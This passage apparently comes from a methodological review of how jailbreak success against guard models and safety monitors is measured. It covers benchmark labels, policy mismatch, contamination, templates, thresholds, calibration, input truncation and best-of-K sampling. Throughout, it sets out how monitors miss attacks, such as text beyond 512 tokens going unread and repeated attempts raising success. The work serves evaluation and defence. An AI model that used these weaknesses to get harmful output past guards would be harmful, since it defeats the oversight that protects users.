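They then graded the ten "Political Activities" questions against OpenAI's policy. An answer to one question would clearly violate the policy, while seven questions were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the questions begin with "Can you" and give no details of any campaign, so a model may interpret them as questions about its abilities. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 answered that it could and requested more information. It also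 treated the campaign as a marketing campaign, because the question never mentions politics.

In their audit, Chouldechova and colleagues graded only those ten questions individually, so nobody knows what share of the 160 is harmless. They also applied only OpenAI's policy, because Chu and colleagues had singled it out, reporting success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. But Chu and colleagues had merged five companies' policies, so a question that OpenAI permits might still break another company's rules.

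Both papers concern chat models, but mislabelled items distort a guard pass rate in the same way. Let q be the share of supposedly harmful items that are harmless, m the guard's miss rate on the harmful ones, and f the rate at which it wrongly flags harmless ones. Then

measured pass rate = (1 − q)m + q(1 − f)

If a guard misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, its measured pass rate on a benchmark that is one-fifth harmless is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 98%, or 23.6%. Harmless requests that the guard correctly let through account for 19.6 percentage points of that. A guard that missed the same share of harmful requests but wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones would score 14% and look safer.

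### The benchmark's policy and the guard's policy

A request can also be harmful under the benchmark's rules but acceptable under the guard's. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), developers typically train guard models, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, on a fixed list of risk categories. The list can change between versions of the same guard. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the first Llama Guard used six categories defined by Meta, while Llama Guard 3 uses 13 defined by the industry consortium MLCommons.

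One of Chu and colleagues' 16 categories is "AI Usage Disclosure". If a guard's list has no such category, the guard will pass its ten questions with or without a jailbreak. The tester would then record ten successful attacks, although the guard did what its developers trained it to do.

Suleymanov and colleagues describe a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to give general wellness advice but no diagnoses. A guard trained to block all medical questions would flag the wellness advice until it was retrained. Newer monitors such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard read a written policy each time they run, as an LLM judge does. Testers can therefore match the monitor's policy to the benchmark, but they have to do this themselves. In Suleymanov and colleagues' comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 2% of the harmful items in AdvBenchM and 76% of those in ToxicChat, and Llama Guard 3 missed similar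 shares.

Results for separate categories can show where a mismatch might lie. *Poly-Guard* tested guards on content that violates Instagram's rules and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The guards' average F1, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* attributes differences like this to gaps in what the guards' developers covered. That is plausible, since most safety policies mention hate speech and fewer mention false identities. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across risk areas, so a guard that is equally capable in two areas could still score lower on the one with harder prompts.

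A study that tests whether a jailbreak transfers to a guard should leave out categories that the guard's policy doesn't cover, because the guard would have passed the plain request too. If the study instead measures how well a company's product is protected, it should keep those categories, since an uncovered category is a gap in protection when the company forbids that content. Reporting a pass rate for each category would let readers make either comparison.

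### Public prompts and new prompts

Training a guard on a benchmark's own questions, known as contamination, would make the guard look better on public prompts than it is against new attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of contamination in ten guard models, using 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may have caused the large drops and recommends choosing guards by how well they generalise, which would favour the IBM model.

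Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts, because accuracy counts correct verdicts on benign prompts as well as harmful ones. The public set includes 500 ordinary conversations, which make about 38% of it benign, while only ten of the 145 new prompts (7%) are benign. A guard that labelled every prompt safe would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a gap of more than 31 points, even if it had memorised nothing.

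Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful prompts across the full dataset, which makes it possible to estimate the comparison for harmful prompts alone. The estimates are ranges because each guard could have classified anywhere from zero to ten of the benign new prompts correctly.

| Guard | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
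| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 18–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
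| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

When only harmful prompts are counted, the drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model barely change, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B catches about a fifth of harmful prompts whether they are public or new, and its higher public score came from the benign conversations. By Young's criterion it would generalise about as well as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. A small gap therefore means little by itself, because a guard that misses most public harmful prompts has little room to do worse on new ones.

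These estimates depend on the dataset's make-up, which the paper reports inconsistently. The rows of its dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total, and the extra prompts are benign. The same table lists 500 in-the-wild jailbreaks and 200 from a second collection, but a later table of error rates lists 401 and 299. The estimates assume 800 harmful and 500 benign public prompts, which matches the stated totals and the later table.

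Subtracting these accuracies from 100% doesn't give the guards' pass rates either. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right on 49.9% of harmful prompts, yet Young reports that it allowed only 12.5% of them. For the remaining 38% or so, it presumably gave replies that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, this guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it. So its pass rate is 12.5% if the surrounding system blocks prompts that get no clear verdict, and about 50% if the system lets them through.

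### How strong the evidence for contamination is

Qwen3Guard's 57.2-point drop is much too large to be sampling error. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, which is far smaller than that drop but larger than the 6.5-point gap reported for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The prompt template is also an unlikely cause, since Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only about a point across seven templates.

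But the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. Young wrote them to sound like business, research or other professional requests, while the JailbreakBench items state their harmful purpose outright. Young acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack expected to succeed, and that the gap could reflect the change in style instead of memorisation.

Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of Young's printed examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a security trainer might ask. In another, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing the vendor database. A guard that labels these prompts safe is arguably correct. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89), but they could have shared a rule that was too strict.

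Mislabelling is still unlikely to explain the whole drop. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9% of the benign prompts in the study. If those rates held for the new prompts, roughly 67% to 75% of the ones labelled harmful would have to be harmless to bring its detection rate down to between 29% and 36%. That seems too many for a set that also includes direct requests for dangerous help.

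The public prompts offer some evidence about style. The guards' average error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% for the JailbreakBench categories but 56.9% for in-the-wild jailbreaks. Both sets were public, and the wild prompts date from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them. Being public evidently doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. However, the wild prompts may be a poor test, because they probably come from the collection in which Piet and colleagues found few complete jailbreaks.

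To separate contamination from the effect of indirect phrasing, a tester could write new requests in the blunt style of JailbreakBench, on the same subjects, and compare a guard's performance on the new and original requests. If the guard did much worse on the new ones, contamination would be the natural explanation. If it did equally well, the problem would lie with indirect requests, which matters at least as much to anyone deploying the guard. Qwen3Guard misses far more of Young's new prompts, but the data don't show how much of the difference is due to memorisation.

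### A detector that scored both 1 and 0

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger contrast. They tested a detector from the security company Protect AI on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model, a mixture of benign prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on these prompts but 0.000 on the 200 JailbreakBench requests. They conclude that it had memorised public attacks and could not generalise to new ones.

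A simpler explanation is that the detector was built for a different kind of input. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a classifier for prompt injection, and lists among its limitations that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The JailbreakBench requests are plain requests for harmful help, with no jailbreak or embedded instruction. A working injection detector should leave them unflagged, and this one flagged none of the 100 harmful requests and about one of the 100 benign ones.

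Memorisation could explain why the detector recognised every jailbreak among the 50 prompts despite the warning on its card. Its training data included a public set of jailbreaks, and Neves and colleagues concede that the language model that wrote the prompts may have reproduced well-known attacks. But they don't show that any of the 50 matched the training data, and a perfect score on so few prompts is weak evidence of anything unusual. A detector with a true error rate of 5% would get all 50 right about 8% of the time. Protect AI also reports a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't used for training, which would be surprising if the detector had only memorised examples.

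The F1 of 0.000 is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues say that they ranked the detectors by the best F1 each could reach at any threshold. With 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. No detector with an adjustable threshold can have a best score below that, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. Their own system's F1 of 0.714 on these requests is only slightly better than the score from flagging everything, and the system flagged 53% of the benign requests at the setting that produced it.

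A study of jailbreak transfer could easily repeat this mistake by using the Protect AI detector as its monitor and JailbreakBench's plain requests as its attacks. It would measure a guard pass rate of 100% without testing the detector on the task it was designed for.

### The age and type of the attacks

Jailbreaks change as companies fix old weaknesses and users find new ones, so the date of an attack set affects the result. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data, and without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Two laboratories could therefore test this detector on real jailbreaks from the same year and report miss rates that differ more than 25-fold.

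The size of that drift depends partly on how Piet and colleagues simulated each jailbreak's popularity. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, each combined with a harmful request. They drew ten for each day in the period, on average half in proportion to a template's votes and half in proportion to how fast its votes were growing, so one newly popular template that the detector often missed could noticeably raise the miss rate. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably have changed their prompts faster.

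Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications largely removed the effect. Piet and colleagues found that the retrained detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of benign prompts, whereas the detector trained only once caught 95.8% at the same false-alarm rate.

But the retrained detector did poorly on types of attack missing from its data. People had written all of the jailbreaks in the dataset, so Piet and colleagues also generated 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN and 1,200 with GCG, two automated methods. About three quarters of each group drew a harmful answer from the target model. The detector missed about 90% of the working AutoDAN prompts and 86% of the working GCG prompts, compared with 0.2% of the human-written jailbreaks when it was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. Nine months of drift had a small effect by comparison.

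## Setting up the monitor: prompt, threshold and position

Two teams can run the same guard model on the same jailbreaks and report different pass rates, because each team decides what instructions to put around the text, which parts of the exchange to give the guard, how to convert its output into "safe" or "unsafe", and how to handle replies that fit neither label.

### The template around the text

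Software inserts each prompt into a template before passing it to a language-model guard. The template specifies what the guard should judge and how it should answer, and often lists the forbidden categories. Developers train each guard with its own template, but testers sometimes use a different one.

Young measured the effect by running five guards with seven templates. Six were the native formats of particular guards, and the seventh was a minimal generic instruction. Young tested every combination on all 1,445 prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

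| Guard | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

None of the five guards scored highest with its own template. The differences are trivial for Qwen3Guard and Granite, because their scores also differ by up to half a point from those in Young's main experiment, which presumably used their own templates. But the template determines whether ShieldGemma-2B ranks above LlamaGuard-3-1B. It scores about ten points higher when both use the template from PromptGuard, another guard, and about eleven points lower when both use the generic one.

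These figures are accuracies, not pass rates. About 65% of the prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 65%, and ShieldGemma-2B scores higher than that with only two of the seven templates. A template that raised accuracy may simply have made the model more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not. Young's template results don't separate misses from false alarms, so they can't show whether this happened.

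### Templates for LLM judges

The tester usually writes the instructions for an LLM judge, so there may be no native template to use instead. Li and colleagues gave four open-weight judge models three widely used templates and asked them to choose between a good translation and a poor one that contained an attack. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge failed to choose the good translation under one attack, Fake Completion.

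| Judge model | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

Arena-Hard is the most robust template for OpenChat and Llama judges but the least robust for Qwen and Mistral judges, so the best choice of template depends on the judge model.

Al Masoud and colleagues say this work shows that the template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. That roughly matches the averages over the three attacks in the template test, where Llama's failure rate was 1.1% with Arena-Hard and 42.8% with Google Vertex, but the effect on a single attack reached 73 points. Changing the judge model matters as much. With Arena-Hard, the average failure rate was 1.1% for Llama and 61.7% for Mistral.

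Li and colleagues also built their own template by swapping components one at a time, using OpenChat as the judge. They report that it consistently outperforms the existing templates. It cut Mistral's average to 17.5%, but OpenChat's average was 6.1%, higher than with the Arena-Hard template (2.1%) or the Google Vertex template (3.1%).

These are pairwise rates, so they include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack. With the Vanilla template, Mistral failed 37.5% to 42.5% of the time under all three attacks, and most of those failures could be ordinary errors.

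Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark is a closer test of safety monitoring, in which general language models decide whether to flag content from seven safety datasets. Hu checked whether each model mainly raised false alarms or mainly missed harmful content, using four models and three datasets. Rewording the policy left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

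### Replies that are not verdicts

An unfamiliar template can also produce replies without a verdict. In Young's template test, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs could not be read as a classification.

Let a be the share of attacks that a guard labels safe and u the share that get no readable verdict. The pass rate is then

- a, if the system blocks prompts that get no verdict
- a + u, if it lets them through
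- a / (1 − u), if the tester leaves them out

The first two rules gave Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the pass rates of 12.5% and about 50% mentioned in the previous section, and the third gives 20%. Young's paper gives two sets of error rates for this guard. According to the text, it allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts and refused 25.7% of benign ones, but a chart caption gives 51% and 34%. Counting every unreadable reply as an error produces rates close to the higher pair.

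Leaving out unreadable replies is risky because they don't occur at random. Across the ten guards, the overall error rate on in-the-wild jailbreaks was 11 points higher than the share of prompts wrongly allowed, and the difference is presumably unreadable replies. For JailbreakBench's plain requests, the difference was about one to three points. Excluding unreadable replies would therefore remove a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the plain requests, and the jailbreaks are what a transfer study is about.

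The problem is avoidable. Hu asked for a short answer in a fixed format, and only 2 of 8,388 outputs were unreadable.

### From a score to a verdict

Testers can also skip the written reply and read the guard's probabilities directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the scores of the two label tokens into a probability:

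p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The guard flags the text if p(unsafe) reaches a threshold, τ. With τ = 0.5, the guard simply gives whichever label is likelier.

Setting a threshold requires knowing where the verdict appears in the monitor's reply. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing guard, argues that Qwen3Guard can't have an adjustable threshold because its reply opens with "Safety:" rather than the verdict. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, scored Qwen3Guard from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", so a tester can evidently get a usable score from it.

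Suppose a guard gives these "unsafe" scores to ten jailbreaks and ten harmless prompts:

- jailbreaks: 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.82, 0.64, 0.48, 0.35, 0.22, 0.12, 0.04
- harmless prompts: 0.71, 0.41, 0.27, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01

| Threshold | Jailbreaks flagged | Guard pass rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 30% | 20% |
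| 0.1 | 9 | 10% | 40% |

One team could report that 60% of jailbreaks got past this guard and another that 10% did, using the same scores but different thresholds. A pass rate is incomplete without the false alarm rate, since a guard that flags everything has a pass rate of zero. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B missed almost the same share of harmful items (7.7% and 7.5%), but Llama flagged 85% of the benign items and Gemma 27%.

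The usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the F1 of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The F1 of Gemma-3 27B, a general model prompted to act as a guard, barely changed with the threshold. A published threshold may also differ from the deployed one. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for Bangla, uses 0.43 in its main experiments but a stricter 0.35 for deployment.

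### Fixing the false alarm rate first

Piet and colleagues choose an acceptable false alarm rate before measuring misses, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks in real use. Without retraining, their detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with the 95.8% reported earlier at a rate of 0.1%.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At the looser setting, the detector misses 20 jailbreaks and blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts. At the stricter setting, it misses 42 jailbreaks and blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts. Many operators would accept 22 more misses to avoid blocking about 9,000 harmless prompts, even though the miss rate more than doubles.

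Fixing the false alarm rate also makes two monitors easier to compare, because neither can look better just by flagging more inputs. At a 1% false alarm rate, Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks and PromptGuard missed 13.1%.

A fixed false alarm rate applies only to the benign prompts used to set it. Piet and colleagues used ordinary conversations. The same threshold would probably give a higher false alarm rate on XSTest, whose harmless prompts were chosen because they sound alarming. The benign set also has to be large. JailbreakBench has 100 benign requests, so a single false alarm is 1%, and the set is too small for setting a rate of 0.1%.

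### What calibration adds

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N verdicts into M groups by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in group m. A perfectly calibrated guard scores zero.

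Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, but Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On a set of jailbreaks from HarmBench, WildGuard classified prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an error of about 14% for Qwen3Guard and 9% for their own guard.

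The meaning of a threshold can change with the dataset. The original Llama Guard's calibration error was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't reliably mean that the guard is 90% sure. A team that copies a threshold from another study still has to measure its own false alarm rate.

Correcting a monitor's calibration can change its verdicts if the threshold is not 0.5. Temperature scaling divides the label scores z by a constant, T, which is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling answers. Hu found that it reduced the calibration error of general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. The verdicts stayed the same because the threshold was 0.5. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a team that blocks at 0.8 would flag the prompt before the correction and pass it afterwards.

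Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, divides each probability by the one the guard gives to a blank input. Llama Guard 2 rated a blank prompt 98.9% likely to be safe. After the correction, it would flag any prompt with an original "unsafe" score above about 1.1%, so the method amounts to sharply lowering the threshold. On prompts, it improved Llama Guard 2's average calibration but raised WildGuard's average calibration error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

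### What the monitor reads

Wang and colleagues' results showed that input and output guards need separate pass rates. Testers also set up output guards differently, with some supplying the user's prompt along with the response and others only the response.

The prompt strongly affects the monitor's verdict on the response. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a blank. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but 16.4% after an unsafe one. It was partly classifying the prompt, although its task was to judge the response.

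*SEA-SafeguardBench* compared the two set-ups using real responses. When both the prompt and the response were harmful, Llama Guard 3 8B classified the prompt as harmful but the response as safe in 16% of cases. This rose to 26% when it judged the response without seeing the prompt. A tester who leaves out the prompt may therefore record more successful attacks against the same guard.

Relying on the prompt helps the guard less when the prompt looks harmless. The guard misclassified more than 99% of exchanges with a safe prompt and a harmful response, often labelling both as safe. That figure probably overstates the weakness, because the benchmark counts ambiguous prompts as safe and ambiguous responses as harmful.

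The target model also affects a monitor's measured performance. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's F1 on responses to HarmBench jailbreaks at 80.0% when Llama 2 wrote the responses and 94.5% when Zephyr did. Some of this gap may come from the number of harmful answers each model gave, since F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rare. With reasoning models, the monitor can also be tested on the reasoning, and *TRACE* scores guards separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response.

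Length limits can also hide text from a monitor. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran Protect AI's prompt-injection detector on 19 bundles of files used to test attacks on AI agents. The software joined the files in each bundle and kept only the first 512 tokens. The detector flagged none of the 19 bundles, but it flagged all three jailbreak-style strings used as a check. This result doesn't show how often the detector read the attack and missed it, or how often the attack came after the first 512 tokens.

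### Releases and sizes

Developers publish several versions and sizes of a guard under one family name. Young found that the smaller model was more accurate in two families and suggested that larger guards may memorise benchmark patterns. The table also gives the same guards' average scores on prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

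| Guard | Accuracy (Young) | Harmful caught | Benign passed | Threshold-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 71.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 75.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 78.3 |

LlamaGuard-3-1B catches more harmful prompts than the 8B model largely because it flags more prompts of both kinds, including 36% of benign ones. Its higher accuracy depends on most of the prompts in Young's dataset being harmful. If 90% of the prompts were benign and each model's error rates stayed the same, the 1B model would be 63% accurate and the 8B model 90%.

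The template could explain the ShieldGemma result. With the generic template, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy was 48.6%, below the 9B model's 54.7%, and Young didn't try other templates on the 9B model. False alarms don't explain the result, because the 2B model's detection rate for harmful prompts is 13 percentage points higher than the 9B model's, while its false alarm rate is less than two points higher.

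The larger model has the higher threshold-free score in both families, which also suggests that size itself isn't the problem. But the two datasets differ too much to rule size out, because *SEA-SafeguardBench* tests languages and cultural knowledge, not jailbreaks.

Newer releases aren't always better either. Llama Guard 4 12B had a threshold-free score of 72.5 on the same prompts, almost eight points below the older Llama Guard 3 8B. Young's set also included a "LlamaGuard-7B" that a community group, not Meta, had uploaded, and it caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts. A study that reports only that jailbreaks passed "Llama Guard" could have tested any of these models.

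### Settings to report

Anyone who wants to repeat or compare a measurement of transfer to a monitor needs to know:

- the monitor's exact release, size and source, including the revision of the model and of its tokenizer, which *Where Agent Defenses Fail* did not record
- the full template, with any list of forbidden categories and, for an LLM judge, the order of the answer options
- which texts the monitor read (the prompt, the reasoning, the response or a combination), and where the software cut off long inputs
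- whether the verdict came from a written reply or from probabilities, and any correction applied to those probabilities
- the threshold, and the false alarm rate it gave on a named set of benign prompts
- how many replies contained no verdict, and whether the tester counted them as passed, blocked or neither

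## Setting the temperature and the number of attempts

A model can refuse a jailbreak the first time and give a harmful answer to the same jailbreak the second time, because language models usually pick each token at random, using probabilities they calculate from the text so far. A tester therefore has to decide how random the answers should be and how many attempts to make for each harmful goal.

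The temperature, t, controls the randomness. If z_j is the model's score for token j, the probability of picking that token is

P(j) = exp(z_j / t) / Σ exp(z_k / t)

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the less likely one has a 10% chance at t = 1. Its chance is about 25% at t = 2 and about 1% at t = 0.5. At t = 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures the result also depends on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

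### From one attempt to K attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a jailbreak's chance of success per attempt, p, is 2% on every goal for a given model, its one-shot rate on that model is 2% and its any-of-100 rate is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

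Real goals differ in difficulty. With n goals and a separate probability p_i for each, the formula becomes

any-of-K rate = 1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − p_i)^K

The table applies it to three sets of goals that all have a one-shot rate of 2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every goal | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 4% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
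| 100% on one goal in fifty, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra attempts don't change the result for a goal that never succeeds or one that always does. For a given average success rate, repetition therefore raises the any-of-K rate most when all goals have the same chance of success. An average one-shot rate of 2% is compatible with any-of-100 rates from 2% to 87%, so converting a one-shot rate into an any-of-K rate requires results for each goal.

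In practice, the rate tends to grow slowly with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to the many items in a typical dataset with tiny single-attempt success rates. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any one item, but it shrinks much more slowly on the hard items, which slows the growth of the average success rate.

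Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of p_i with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K this gives

any-of-K rate ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals have a success rate near zero, so the overall rate climbs slowly. (One remark in the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with rapid growth, but the formula is clear.)

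Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the text augmentation attack succeeded on fewer requests than ADV-LLM with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

Few testers can run 1,000 attempts per goal, so some extrapolate from fewer. The obvious method puts each goal's success rate over 100 attempts into the formula. Its estimates differed from the true any-of-1,000 rate by 12.0 points on average and were too low in 11 of 12 combinations of attack, target and success judge. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The method then gives an estimate of zero, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The Beta model cut the average error to 1.7 points,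 but its fitted values apply only to the attack, target, success judge and list of requests used to fit them.

### Best of 392 against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set one method's success rate over many attempts against another's over a single attempt. Generation Exploitation sends harmful requests unchanged and varies the target model's sampling settings. The paper introducing it reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one. GCG got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the comparison can't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 responses, using the intermediate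 prompts from its 500 optimisation steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero.

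A small shift of this kind has a large effect. If attempts always succeed on 20 of 100 goals and never on the rest, the one-shot and any-of-49 rates are both 20%. If attempts instead succeed 80% of the time on those 20 goals and 5% of the time on the other 80, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is about 94%.

An any-of-K rate for a jailbreak therefore needs a baseline in which the tester sends the plain request K times. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on the 160 forbidden questions from Chu and colleagues, drawing 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. The any-of-50 rate was 83%, close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues had reported for the best jailbreak on that model, although the two studies used different success judges. Some of the questions are harmless, so the 83% doesn't measure real harm.

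Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test without raising the temperature. They sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at 0.8, the default in the software they used. In their main benchmark, one response per request had produced no successes at all. With 100 responses, the strictest of their three evaluators counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. (The other two evaluators gave 80% and 100%.)

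These results are consistent. If every request had a 0.7% success rate per response, about 50% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If 50 such requests were each tried once, there would be about a 70% chance of no successes.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing how many attempts each one got. In the original protocol, an attack called rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds and succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, a fixed template, got one response per request and succeeded on 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

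The gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests. But rewriting lost four of its five starting points along with most of its attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer starting points from that of fewer attempts. DeepInception's improvement is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, at least one of five responses would have succeeded on 85% of requests. The actual rate of 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

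*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common budget to prevent such mismatches. Each attack gets at most B responses from the target model per request and stops at the first success. The tester reports the success rate at every budget up to B and the average number of responses used. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with a budget of five responses, TAP succeeded on 60.5% and Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, on 43.5%. With a budget of 100, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

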